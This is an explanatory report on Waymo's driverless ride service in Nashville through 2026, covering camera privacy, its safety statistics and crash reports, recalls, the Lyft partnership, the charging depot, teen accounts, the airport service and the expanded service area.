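The strongest praise came from people who cannot drive. James Brown, president of the National Federation of the Blind of Tennessee, said that every ride of his life had depended on someone else until Waymo arrived. Grace Sutherland Smith, who runs the charity AgeWell Middle Tennessee, thought that booking in advance could spare relatives from taking time off work to drive older people to appointments. Waymo published both statements and works with both organizations in Nashville, so they are not a random sample of opinion. Even so, being able to travel without relying on a driver's goodwill is a real gain, and averages and complaint counts do not measure it.

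A Waymo can give more independence to older and disabled people who can walk to the curb and use a phone, but it may be useless to those who need physical support to reach the car. Monique McClain, co-president of the Tennessee Drivers' Union, warned in 2025 that elderly riders who struggle with technology and travelers who need help with their luggage would miss having a driver.

Public opinion was divided, and readers of The Tennessean, the city's daily newspaper, split evenly in an informal poll. Some residents were openly hostile. Chris Crofton, a comedian who writes an advice column for Nashville Scene, printed a letter from a reader who had to fight the impulse to run Waymos off the road, and AutoKaam quoted a social media post asking "how do they burn?" These reactions are extreme, but they help explain why Waymo might want cameras running on a parked car.

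### The dispute over cameras

In August, attention turned from how the cars drove to what they recorded. By then Waymo had about 50 cars in Nashville, and some waited for their next passenger on residential streets. The Pamphleteer's *Trust Me, Bro*, published on 20 August, objected that the cars' microphones and outside cameras keep recording while the cars are parked. The cameras can pick up the faces of people walking past and the license plates of residents' cars. The next day, de Boer wrote in *Across Nashville, Parked Waymos Are Recording Your Neighborhood* that Waymo had disclosed no fixed limit on how long it keeps the data.

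Waymo says it does not use facial recognition or other biometric technology to identify people. According to The Pamphleteer, the company says it collects the recordings mainly to drive safely, map its surroundings and improve its system. The microphones help the car detect sirens on the road. These reasons justify recording from a moving car much better than from one that has been sitting outside somebody's house for 40 minutes.

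Protecting the car is a better reason for recording. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the University of Toronto, told Michigan Public (2026) that Waymo has a compelling interest in protecting its cars, and compared its cameras to a taxi driver watching passengers in the mirror. But he was talking about cameras inside the car. Passengers have chosen to get in and have accepted Waymo's terms, while someone walking past a parked Waymo has agreed to nothing and may not know that it is recording.

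The Tennessee Information Protection Act, in force since July 2025, gives consumers some rights over the data that large companies hold about them. The Pamphleteer, a newsletter, thought Waymo was big enough for the Act to apply, but doubted that it lets everyone who passes a camera tell the company to stop filming.

Even a clear right would be awkward to use. Without facial recognition, Waymo would need to know where and when a person passed the car to find them in its recordings, so residents would have to write down the time and place of each encounter. Still, Waymo's *Exercising your privacy rights* offers people in the United Kingdom a form for requests about personal data collected by its cars' exterior sensors.

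The Pamphleteer expected police access to the cars' recordings to become the main point of conflict. Waymo says it will hand over recordings in response to valid legal requests. The newsletter wrote that the company had already done so, but named no case in Nashville. Cars that film the streets all day could become a police surveillance network even if nobody planned one. Metro politicians had already fought over license plate readers and drones, and 50 Waymos would cover many streets that have neither.

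Reports from Phoenix suggest that police do not get the footage easily. Focal News' *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) found that officers investigating hit-and-runs involving Waymos had repeatedly asked for video and never received it. Waymo told the outlet that it generally requires a warrant or a court order, citing privacy. That policy protects bystanders from casual searches, but Waymo decides when to resist a request and could relax the policy later. The policy also hinders investigations when the video would identify a driver who fled.

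The Pamphleteer is an opinionated newsletter. In August, the dispute consisted of press criticism and a prediction that the Metro Council would take it up. The council could ask Waymo to delete footage sooner or keep its waiting cars off residential streets, but state law leaves it little power to require either. It could still limit how long vehicles of any kind can park on those streets.

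## The safety record and what Nashville's data can show

When Waymo launched in Nashville, it claimed that its cars had achieved a 13-fold reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death over more than 170 million miles, according to Awan's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in Nashville* (2026). In June, when it opened the service to everyone, Waymo put the reduction at 94%, based on more than 220 million miles, but neither mileage total includes driving in Nashville.

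A 13-fold reduction means that Waymo's cars had one such crash for every 13 that human drivers would have had. That is a reduction of about 92%, the figure Waymo (2026) published in March. At percentages this high, a small change can sound like a big improvement when it is given as a multiple. A 94% reduction is about 17-fold, and a 95% reduction is 20-fold.

For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction in March was 82%, or less than sixfold, so the 13-fold figure does not apply to injuries in general. Awan's statement that Waymo had achieved "the same reduction in crashes involving pedestrians" refers to a separate comparison, which covers only pedestrian crashes in which someone was hurt.

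On 24 September, Waymo published newer results through June 2026. They show 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 82% fewer with any injury. The table gives the rates per million miles from Waymo's safety data page.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious-injury crashes, Waymo | Serious-injury crashes, humans | Any-injury crashes, Waymo | Any-injury crashes, humans |
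|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

The serious-injury result depends on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had three, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, so the differences between 92%, 94% and 95% mean little. One more serious crash would have cut the reduction from about 19-fold to less than 15-fold. Chance affects the injury figure less because it is based on roughly 180 Waymo crashes.

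### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo counts its own crashes using reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Waymo includes any crash in which the car was driverless and came into contact with something, regardless of who was at fault.

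The comparison leaves out cars in valid parking spaces and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records of human crashes omit such vehicles too. This makes the Waymo and human figures comparable, but it can also leave out crashes that a Waymo helped cause, such as when it stops oddly and two other cars collide while avoiding it.

Waymo requests the police report and counts a crash as a serious-injury crash if the officer recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. If the report has not arrived by publication, Waymo marks the case "unknown", so a recent count could still rise.

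Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark in several steps:

1. They collect police-reported crashes and total miles driven from state records for the counties where Waymo operates.
2. They keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, leaving out freeways.
3. They divide the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles driven.
4. They adjust the result to match the parts of the county where Waymo's cars drive most.
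5. For the any-injury figure, they add an estimate of the crashes that nobody reported to the police.

The third step counts vehicles because a crash between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, while a crash between a Waymo and a human driver usually involves only one Waymo. Critics who divide human crashes by human miles make human drivers look much safer than they are. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles were involved in those crashes.

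Adjusting for location can change the benchmark a great deal. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. They average 2.8 injury crashes per million miles. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the benchmark should be 4.8, the rate human drivers would have with that mix of streets. The adjusted benchmark for crashes causing any injury is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

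The correction for unreported crashes matters less. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo's researchers raise the human rate to account for them. Without the correction, the overall benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and the reduction from 82% to about 74%. They don't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, although some of those crashes probably go unreported too, which makes these two comparisons slightly less favorable to Waymo.

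Kusano and colleagues at Waymo developed much of this method in two peer-reviewed studies, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes. In the 2024 study, which covered 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes. In the 2025 study, which covered 56.7 million miles, they sorted crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

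That pattern continues in the newest data. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 169 and 88, a reduction of only 48%, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Software that never runs a red light can prevent many intersection crashes, but it has less control over a driver who follows too closely. Sudden braking could also contribute. The totals do not separate crashes in which the Waymo was in front from those in which it was behind.

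### Objections to the figures

Waymo has an interest in the result and chose the measures, but it publishes its mileage and crash lists so that others can repeat the work, and the best outside check largely supports its findings. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the insurers' institute IIHS reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. It found 64 such crashes involving driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo reported. IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions, so its study is a better check on Waymo's analysis than on the underlying data.

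The IIHS results varied widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result came from a small sample, and Waymo's later data for the city show 84% fewer injury crashes. Judging the Austin service on its first few months could have led to the wrong conclusion, and the same is true of Nashville.

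Another objection is that Waymo compares its cars with an average of human drivers that includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, while a passenger in Nashville may be choosing between a Waymo and a sober Lyft driver. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on existing traffic, and that nobody publishes suitable mileage data for sober drivers or ride-hailing drivers. This is a fair account of the data, but the comparison still doesn't show whether a Waymo is safer than a sober Lyft driver.

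The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. In the Swiss Re insurance study, which covered 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The benchmark accounts for much of this by using the same counties and excluding freeways, but it accounts less well for weather. Waymo can take its cars off the road in an ice storm, while the human figures still include the crashes of people who keep driving, which makes Waymo look better. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, which probably makes Waymo look worse, because crash rates are higher late at night, when many people want a taxi.

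Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, which could lower their injury rate because nobody is inside to be hurt. Waymo responds convincingly that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags inflate whether or not the Waymo is carrying a passenger. The reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo includes them in its "serious injury or worse" category but publishes no separate comparison, because it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically meaningful. It points to a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which Waymo's system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A simulation cannot replace a real driving record, so the 94% figure Waymo used in Nashville should not be read as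 94% fewer deaths.

Traffic deaths have not visibly fallen in the cities where Waymo operates because it has far too few cars to affect the totals, however safe they are. In the IIHS study, human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years, more than 4,000 times Waymo's total. Even if Waymo had prevented every crash expected from its share of the driving, the citywide totals would have dropped by about 0.02%. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, but that would still be only about 0.4% of the traffic in those four areas.

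Some safety advocates call the data incomplete, as Hawkins reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (2026). They are right in at least one respect, since a car that blocks a street or turns into oncoming traffic does not appear in the statistics unless something hits it. So even if Waymo added Nashville to its data, the figures would not include the incidents that residents filmed there in the spring.

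### An estimate for Nashville

The figures Waymo cited in June stop at the end of March 2026, a week before public rides began in Nashville. The September results extend through the first 12 weeks of public service but cover only the five older areas. Leaving out a new city like Nashville is normal. Waymo (2025) published its Atlanta mileage but made no comparison with human drivers there because the cars had not driven far enough.

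Nashville's mileage can be roughly estimated from the size of its fleet. In May 2026, Waymo reported 3,791 cars capable of driverless operation, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The fleet drove 4 million miles a week, or about 150 miles a day per car. Nashville had around two dozen cars in April and about 50 in August. The other fleet sizes in the table are assumptions, as is the lower daily mileage before the public opening.

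| Period in 2026 | Days | Average cars | Miles per car per day | Driverless miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February to 6 April | 57 | 20 | 75 | 86,000 |
| 7 April to 30 June | 85 | 30 | 150 | 383,000 |
| 1 July to 31 August | 62 | 45 | 150 | 419,000 |
| 1 September to 30 November | 91 | 60 | 150 | 819,000 |
| Total | 295 | | | About 1.7 million |

The true total could easily be half or twice as much. The size of the fall fleet is the least certain number, and cars in a new service may be less busy than those in Phoenix.

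Waymo has no published benchmark for Nashville either. The average human rate across its five areas is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have about 0.36 such crashes over the same distance. The expected number is 0.17 at Phoenix's rate and 0.66 at San Francisco's. At any of these rates, the most likely number of serious-injury crashes for average human drivers is zero.

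A record with no serious crashes would therefore prove very little. Average human drivers would be expected to have 0.36 serious crashes, which gives them a 70% chance of having none. A system twice as dangerous would have a 49% chance, and one that was 95% safer would have a 98% chance. A count of zero could rule out only a far more dangerous system, such as one ten times as dangerous as human drivers, which would have about a 3% chance of having no serious crashes.

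One serious crash would be more informative than none, but far from proof. The chance of at least one is about 30% if the cars are no safer than human drivers, and about 2% if they are 95% safer. Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, so someone else might be entirely to blame for that one crash.

Waymo would need to drive about 14 million miles in Nashville without a serious crash to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that its cars have fewer such crashes than human drivers do. A fleet of 60 cars would take more than four years to drive that far, and a fleet of 500 would take about six months. Waymo has driven more miles in Atlanta, but still not enough. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 5.4 million miles there without a serious-injury crash, a distance over which a typical driver would have had about 1.2. Average drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none, and Waymo claimed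 statistical significance in Atlanta only for airbag and injury crashes.

Injuries of any severity are the better measure for Nashville because they are much more common. Over 1.7 million miles, human drivers would have had about six injury crashes at the five-area average rate, or about 11 at Atlanta's. If Waymo had no more than one, that would be real evidence that its cars were safer.

### Nashville's federal crash reports

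Platform Aeronaut, a website that reproduces the crash reports that companies file under the Standing General Order, has at least six reports from Nashville for January to June 2026. None involves a reported injury, and in all six another vehicle ran into a Waymo.

Four of the cars were driverless. In February, an SUV ran a stop sign shortly after 2 a.m. and hit the side of a Waymo crossing the intersection at 16 miles per hour (Platform Aeronaut, *Report 30270-14151*, 2026). In April, a pickup truck waiting at a red light reversed into the Waymo behind it (*Report 30270-14891*), and in May a van did much the same (*Report 30270-15256*). In June, a van swerved into a parking lane and hit a parked Waymo, which needed a tow truck (*Report 30270-15392*).

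The other two cars had safety drivers. In the January collision, a pickup ran a red light and struck the SUV, which spun into the stationary Waymo, according to *Report 30270-13652*. In May, a heavy truck reversed into a Waymo on an interstate after the safety driver had switched to manual control, according to *Report 30270-15302*. So Waymo was testing on Nashville's interstates while its passenger service kept to ordinary streets.

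Waymo wrote these accounts, and NHTSA does not treat them as findings of fault. Still, the software seems unlikely to have caused a van to hit a parked car. Its role in the crashes with reversing vehicles is less clear. A human driver might have honked or backed away, and none of the three narratives mentions the Waymo doing either.

The driverless cars had covered about 470,000 miles by the end of June, by the estimate above. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.8 injury crashes over that distance, with a 17% chance of having none. Nashville's record is mildly encouraging, but the list may be incomplete and ends before the fleet did most of its driving.

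The reports also omit some minor collisions. Since June 2025, companies do not have to report an injury-free crash in which another vehicle hits their car and causes less than $1,000 of damage, unless another reporting condition applies. They must still report small collisions in which their own car strikes something.

### Faults shared by the whole fleet

Crash rates average over millions of ordinary miles, so they can look excellent even when the whole fleet shares a serious weakness in a rare situation. When Waymo finds such a defect, it may issue a recall. A software recall usually means sending out an update or restricting where the cars drive, rather than returning them to a workshop.

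The school-bus recall followed incidents in which Waymos passed stopped buses. An update on 17 November 2025 failed to solve the problem, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. Waymo then sent new software to the whole fleet and kept the cars in operation. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing.

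Nashville's test cars, which still had safety drivers at the time, presumably received the same software, since the update went to every vehicle. The unconfirmed allegation that a Waymo ignored a school bus in Nashville came in April, after both attempts at a fix, so it would be serious if confirmed.

The flooded-road recall applied to Nashville's driverless cars. On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and drove on. Waymo restricted the fleet that same day, its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, and the company filed the recall report on 6 May. The recall covered every Waymo capable of driverless operation, so it must have included the cars that had been carrying passengers in Nashville for two weeks. According to the report, Waymo owns all 3,791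 of the recalled cars.

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This did not make the software any better at dealing with deep water, and Waymo told NHTSA that it was still working on a final remedy. Seven weeks later, Waymo gave its assurance about "fast-changing weather" in Nashville. The assurance was reasonable if it meant that the cars would stay off the road, but passengers could easily have taken it to mean that the cars could drive through a storm.

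In September, The Next Web reported that Waymo had recently paused service in five cities after its cars repeatedly drove into floodwater and a software update failed to prevent this. The article did not name the cities. Nashville was probably not one of them, because the article was about the Nashville service and did not mention a pause there.

The problem returned in San Francisco on 18 November, when several Waymos could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). One blocked the intersection of Oak and Cole Streets and another broke down on Bayshore Boulevard, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, but it did not suspend service until about 11 a.m., too late to prevent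 these problems.

Waymo acted sooner the following week, pausing its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storm and unusually high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Earlier that month, California had temporarily banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles forming a roadblock.

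The November pauses applied only to the Bay Area, and the freeway ban only to California, so neither stopped the cars in Nashville. But the weakness behind the pauses could also affect Nashville, which gets sudden thunderstorms and flash floods. The cars there depend on Waymo noticing the danger in time. Tennessee has no permit system through which it could impose a restriction like California's, so the decision to pause is Waymo's unless federal regulators step in.

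## Waymo cars on the Lyft app, the new depot and the airport, September to November 2026

Lyft began matching its Nashville customers with Waymo's cars on 9 September 2026, eleven weeks after Waymo opened its own app to everyone in the city. Lyft listed five areas for the launch: Downtown/Broadway, North Nashville/Germantown, East Nashville, Midtown and South Nashville. Trips had to start and end inside Waymo's service area, according to Engadget's *Lyft is now offering Waymo rides in Nashville*. The cars did not yet reach Bellevue, Antioch or Madison, which are farther from the center, according to Tamburin and Muller's *Lyft expands its Waymo robotaxi partnership in Nashville* (2026).

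Customers could get a Waymo on four of Lyft's ride types:

- **Standard** is the ordinary Lyft ride.
- **Priority Pickup** costs more and aims to bring a car sooner.
- **Wait & Save** costs less, and the customer waits longer.
- **Extra Comfort** costs more and normally brings a newer, roomier car.

Lyft does not charge extra for a Waymo, so a customer pays the usual fare for the ride type. The same trip in the same Jaguar could therefore have four different prices, depending on which type the customer books. The ride may be slightly cheaper than one with a human driver because there is no driver to tip.

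Customers who prefer a human driver can decline a Waymo for a particular trip or opt out of driverless cars altogether. But accounts differ on whether they must opt in first. Tamburin and Muller wrote that someone using the app "might automatically get a Waymo". On its page for Nashville riders, Lyft tells customers to open their ride settings, select "Autonomous vehicles" and agree to Waymo's terms of service. Most likely, customers must agree to those terms before they can ride in a Waymo, and the app then matches them automatically. Whether customers must opt in affects how many Waymo gains, because many people never change an app's settings.

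In *Lyft riders in Nashville can now be matched with Waymo robotaxis*, Alvarez (2026) called Nashville the first market where people could book Waymo's cars through both Waymo's app and another company's. This claim overlooks the earlier arrangements in Phoenix.

### One ride on each app

Suppose a woman wants to go from a restaurant in Germantown to her apartment in the Gulch.

A rider enters her destination in Lyft's app, chooses Standard and sees a price. The app looks for a car, which may be a Waymo or one with a human driver. If it offers a Waymo, she can accept or decline. When the Waymo, a Jaguar, arrives, she taps "Unlock car" on her phone, gets in and taps "Start ride". If she wants to get out early, she taps "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen, and the car looks for the closest place to stop.

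On Waymo's app, she has to wait or use another service if no Waymo is free. She unlocks the car with the app and can start the trip from her phone or the passenger screen. Waymo's *In-car features* explains that customers can save their preferred temperature, legroom and audio in the app, so the car arrives with those settings. She can end the ride early the same way as on Lyft.

| | Waymo's app | Lyft's app |
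|---|---|---|
| Choice of car | Always a Waymo | A Waymo or a human driver |
| Fare | Waymo's price | Lyft's usual price for the ride type |
| Unlocking | Through Waymo's app | Through Lyft's app |
| Cabin settings | Saved in advance or set in the car | Set in the car |
| Live support | Waymo, by app or in-car screen | Lyft's app or Waymo's in-car screen |

Someone with both apps can compare two prices for what may be the same car. "No extra cost" means only that Lyft charges the same for a Waymo as for a human driver in its app. Waymo's app could charge more or less for that trip, and which app is cheaper could change from hour to hour.

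Lyft customers can also still share their location, call for emergency help through the security company ADT, and earn the same rewards as on other Lyft rides. Having two sources of support could confuse riders when something goes wrong. If a car is stuck at a junction, the in-car screen is probably the better choice, because Waymo's staff can see what the car is doing. Lyft is the more obvious place to ask about a fare.

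### Which requests get a Waymo

A request on Lyft's app has to meet four conditions:

1. The trip starts and ends inside the service area.
2. The customer has chosen one of the four ride types.
3. The customer has accepted Waymo's terms and has not opted out.
4. Waymo has a suitable car available for Lyft's customers.

If a request fails any of these, Lyft can still send a human driver. Alvarez said human drivers still served the whole Nashville area, including places the Waymos did not reach.

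Bird of Lyft told Axios that the companies weigh location, distance and supply for requests that qualify, but those factors do not settle every choice. In a hypothetical case, a Jaguar has just dropped off a passenger in 12 South, two minutes from a Lyft customer and nine minutes from a Waymo customer. Sending the car to the Lyft customer reduces the distance it drives empty, but the Waymo customer keeps waiting. If it goes to the Waymo customer instead, a human driver can pick up the Lyft customer and both get a ride, but the car drives for nine minutes without a fare.

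The companies have not explained how they resolve such conflicts. In its launch information, Lyft did not say what share of eligible requests end in a Waymo, or whether customers who decline one wait longer for a human driver. Matches were probably uncommon in the first weeks, because Waymo had only about 50 cars in the city in August and its own customers were using them too. Lyft also told Engadget that availability would grow over the coming weeks.

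### An invented day with 100 cars

How much the second app helps depends on when its customers want to travel. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Waymo has 100 cars in a service area of 60 square miles. Each ride occupies a car for 24 minutes, 9 to reach and pick up the passenger and 15 with the passenger on board. A car costs $200 a day whether it moves or not, and each ride adds $3 for electricity, cleaning and wear. Between 2 a.m. and 7 a.m., half the cars are off the road for charging and cleaning.

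| Period | Cars available | Waymo rides per hour | Lyft rides per hour | Free cars without Lyft | Free cars with Lyft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a.m. to 7 a.m. | 50 | 20 | 10 | 42 | 38 |
| 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 100 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 28 |
| 5 p.m. to 2 a.m. | 100 | 200 | 25 | 20 | 10 |

Lyft's customers would like far more than 25 rides an hour in the evening, but Waymo limits Lyft rides so that 10 cars stay available. Without that limit, every car could be busy and Waymo's own customers would have to wait.

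Waiting times depend on how many cars are free. If free cars are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one is half the square root of the area per free car. With 60 free cars in 60 square miles, that distance is half a mile. If the street layout adds 30% to the distance and the car averages 15 miles per hour, it arrives in about 2.6 minutes. With 10 free cars in the same area, the wait is about 6.4 minutes.

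The next table compares three arrangements over the whole day. In the last one, Waymo takes no Lyft requests between 5 p.m. and 2 a.m.

| | Waymo's app only | Both apps all day | Both apps except evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides | 2,900 | 3,975 | 3,750 |
| Utilization | 34% | 46% | 44% |
| Cost per ride | $9.90 | $8.03 | $8.33 |
| Average wait for Waymo's customers | 3.8 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

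Offering the cars on Lyft all day increases rides by 37% and cuts the cost of each ride by 19%. It also makes Waymo's own customers wait longer, by nearly two minutes in the evening.

Most of the benefit comes from the daytime, when 60 cars would otherwise be idle. Dropping Lyft's evening requests raises the cost by only 30 cents a ride and returns the evening wait to its earlier level. Waymo decides how many cars to offer Lyft, so it could run the service this way, though neither company has announced that it does. Lyft customers may therefore be less likely to get a Waymo at midnight than at lunchtime.

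The example assumes that every Lyft ride is additional, but the gain is smaller if some of those customers would otherwise have booked through Waymo's app. It also assumes that the cars can do the extra rides without spending more time charging, which becomes doubtful as they get busier.

### The depot near the airport

Waymo could not add many cars until Flexdrive had somewhere to charge and clean them. Flexdrive's chief executive called the new 80,000-square-foot depot the fleet's "long-term home", which implies that the cars had been using a temporary site. In April, Parks also described crews "rewiring" it, so Flexdrive was probably converting an existing building, although both companies call the depot purpose-built in their publicity.

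*Hundreds Of Waymo Vehicles To Be Added In Nashville Fleet* (Byrom, 2026) reported on 5 October that the depot would open near the airport on 12 October and that hundreds more cars were coming. The depot probably opened at about that time. Byrom drove past the airport on 13 October and saw more Waymos than she could count, though some may have been there for the new airport service, which began that day.

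Byrom also wrote that the depot would "monitor" the cars. This most likely refers to Flexdrive's tracking software, not to remote assistance.

An ordinary parking lot needs roughly 320 square feet per car, including lanes. At that rate, the depot's 80,000 square feet would hold about 250 cars, with no room for workshops or cleaning bays. A fleet of several hundred would fit only if many cars were out at any moment or the depot had a separate yard.

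The plan is for more than 70 full-time jobs to cover a service that runs all day, every day. If 70 people each work 40 hours a week, about 17 are on duty at any time, including managers and coordinators. That is one for every three cars in a fleet of about 50, or one for every 18 in a fleet of 300. Flexdrive's first hire in Nashville, whom Parks names only as Jonathan, had driven on Lyft's platform for more than 10 years and became an operations lead.

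### A night at the depot

The duties that the companies have listed for Flexdrive suggest a night like the following, although the times are invented.

At 1:40 a.m., a Jaguar with a low battery drops off its last passenger in East Nashville. Demand is falling, so the car drives to the depot instead of waiting for another request. Flexdrive's software records its arrival, and an employee plugs it in.

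While the car charges, a cleaner removes rubbish, wipes the seats and finds a phone under one of them. A technician checks the tires and looks for dirt or damage on the cameras and lidar covers. Flexdrive can replace a worn tire that night. By 3:30 a.m., the Jaguar has enough charge for the next day, and an employee unplugs it to make room for another car. The Jaguar leaves before the morning commute.

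The slowest of these jobs limits how many cars can go out. Suppose a car uses 73 kilowatt-hours a day and a charger supplies 60 kilowatts. Charging takes about 73 minutes, or roughly 90 with the time to swap cars, so one charger can serve three cars between 2 a.m. and 7 a.m. A fleet of 100 needs 34 chargers. With only 20, Flexdrive can charge 60 cars overnight, and the other 40 have to charge when they could be carrying passengers.

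Cleaning also limits how many cars are ready by morning. If each car takes 20 minutes, one cleaner can do 15 cars in those five hours, and four can do 60. Installing another 20 chargers would therefore not put more clean cars on the road in the morning unless Flexdrive also hired cleaners or cleaned some cars during the day.

In the invented day above, adding Lyft's requests raises each car's rides from 29 to about 40. If each ride covers 5 miles, including the empty drive to the passenger, the daily distance rises from 145 miles to about 200. At 2 miles per kilowatt-hour, the car then needs about 100 kilowatt-hours, more than the Jaguar's 90-kilowatt-hour battery. It has to charge again during the day, and loses some of the added rides while it does.

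The charging and cleaning sites planned around the service area would reduce that loss, but Parks said they would come later, so at first the main depot had to do most of the charging and cleaning.

### Accounts for teenagers

On 22 September, Waymo began letting people aged 13 to 17 ride alone in Nashville, using accounts linked to a parent's or guardian's. Parents can follow the trip and get the receipts, and Waymo provides specially trained support agents. Phoenix was the only other market where minors could use the service, according to Williams's *Local Waymo service now available to teens ages 13-17*.

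Waymo said the accounts worked across 50 square miles, although in April it had put its service area at 60. It did not explain the difference in its announcement. Teenagers may have had a smaller zone, or Waymo may have used a rounder or older figure.

The accounts could help fill the cars between the end of school and the evening rush. They also make it hard for parents to meet their legal responsibility for a child's seat belt, because the child is riding alone.

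Waymo supported the case for teen accounts with a study done with the Legacy Institute and the Boys & Girls Clubs of the Valley, a youth charity in the Phoenix area. Among young people doing summer internships, reported stress fell from 86% to 43% when they had Waymo rides for commuting. Waymo's summary doesn't include the number of participants or a comparison with interns who had another reliable way to travel. The drop may be due more to having a dependable ride than to the absence of a driver.

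Lyft's launch information does not mention these accounts being available in the Lyft app. A teenager needs a Waymo account linked to a parent's, so a parent who uses only Lyft would also have to sign up for Waymo.

### The airport

Waymo started carrying passengers to and from Nashville International Airport on 13 October, after testing there since at least April. *Waymo Officially Begins Service At BNA* (Byrom, 2026) says this was the airport's first fully driverless ride service and began with selected riders before a wider opening. The cars use the D1 curb at the Ground Transportation Center. Nashville Scene reported the news the next day in *Waymo Robotaxi Service Expands to BNA* (Akers, 2026).

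The new depot was convenient for airport trips because a car with a low battery could drop off a passenger at the terminal and charge nearby, and a freshly charged car could start its day close to arriving travelers.

The trip from the airport to downtown may still be slow. When public rides began in April, the cars avoided the interstates, which are the usual route. If they still do, a traveler in a hurry would be better off with a human driver.

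Lyft customers probably had to wait longer than Waymo app users for driverless airport rides to become available. On 12 November, a month after Waymo's airport service began, Tessier (2026) reported in *Lyft accélère le déploiement des robotaxis Waymo* that Lyft planned to enlarge the Waymo fleet in Nashville and expand its driverless service, notably to the airport. This suggests that Lyft customers could not yet count on getting a Waymo there. The delay matters because many visitors land with Lyft on their phones and have never used Waymo's app.

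### Green Hills and the larger service area

By 28 October, Waymo had added Green Hills, a shopping and residential district southwest of downtown, and several other areas. Williams put the enlarged service area at about 80 square miles. That is a third more than in April, but only about 16% of Davidson County.

The number of possible trips grew faster than the area, because a ride must start and end inside it. Previously, a resident of Green Hills could not take a Waymo downtown, even though the cars served that area. If places to go were spread evenly, a third more area would allow about 78% more combinations of start and destination. The real increase was probably smaller, since fewer people travel to the outer districts than to Broadway.

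Expanding from 60 to 80 square miles also spreads the cars more thinly. With the same number of free cars, the nearest one would be about 15% farther away on average. Waymo would need a third more free cars to keep waiting times the same, so the larger area depended on the depot too.

It is less clear whether Lyft's customers got the new districts at the same time. Engadget reported that Lyft rides covered the same area as Waymo's own service. If that was still true, Green Hills would have been added to both apps together, but Lyft's September list of neighborhoods does not include it. Someone in Green Hills can be more confident of getting a Waymo through Waymo's app than through Lyft's.

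### The position in December

At the beginning of December 2026, Waymo's app offered more of the driverless service than Lyft's did.

| Part of the service | Waymo's app | Lyft's app |
|---|---|---|
| Central Nashville | Open to everyone since June | Since 9 September, if a Waymo is available |
| Accounts for ages 13 to 17 | Since 22 September | Not announced |
| Airport | Since 13 October, with selected riders first | Planned, according to Tessier in November |
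| Green Hills and other new districts | Since late October | Likely, but unconfirmed |
| Rest of the Nashville area | No | Human drivers only |

The last firm figure for the size of the fleet was about 50 cars, in August. The depot could hold several times that number, but Tessier's November report still described the larger fleet as a plan, so Waymo had probably not yet brought in all of the promised hundreds of cars.

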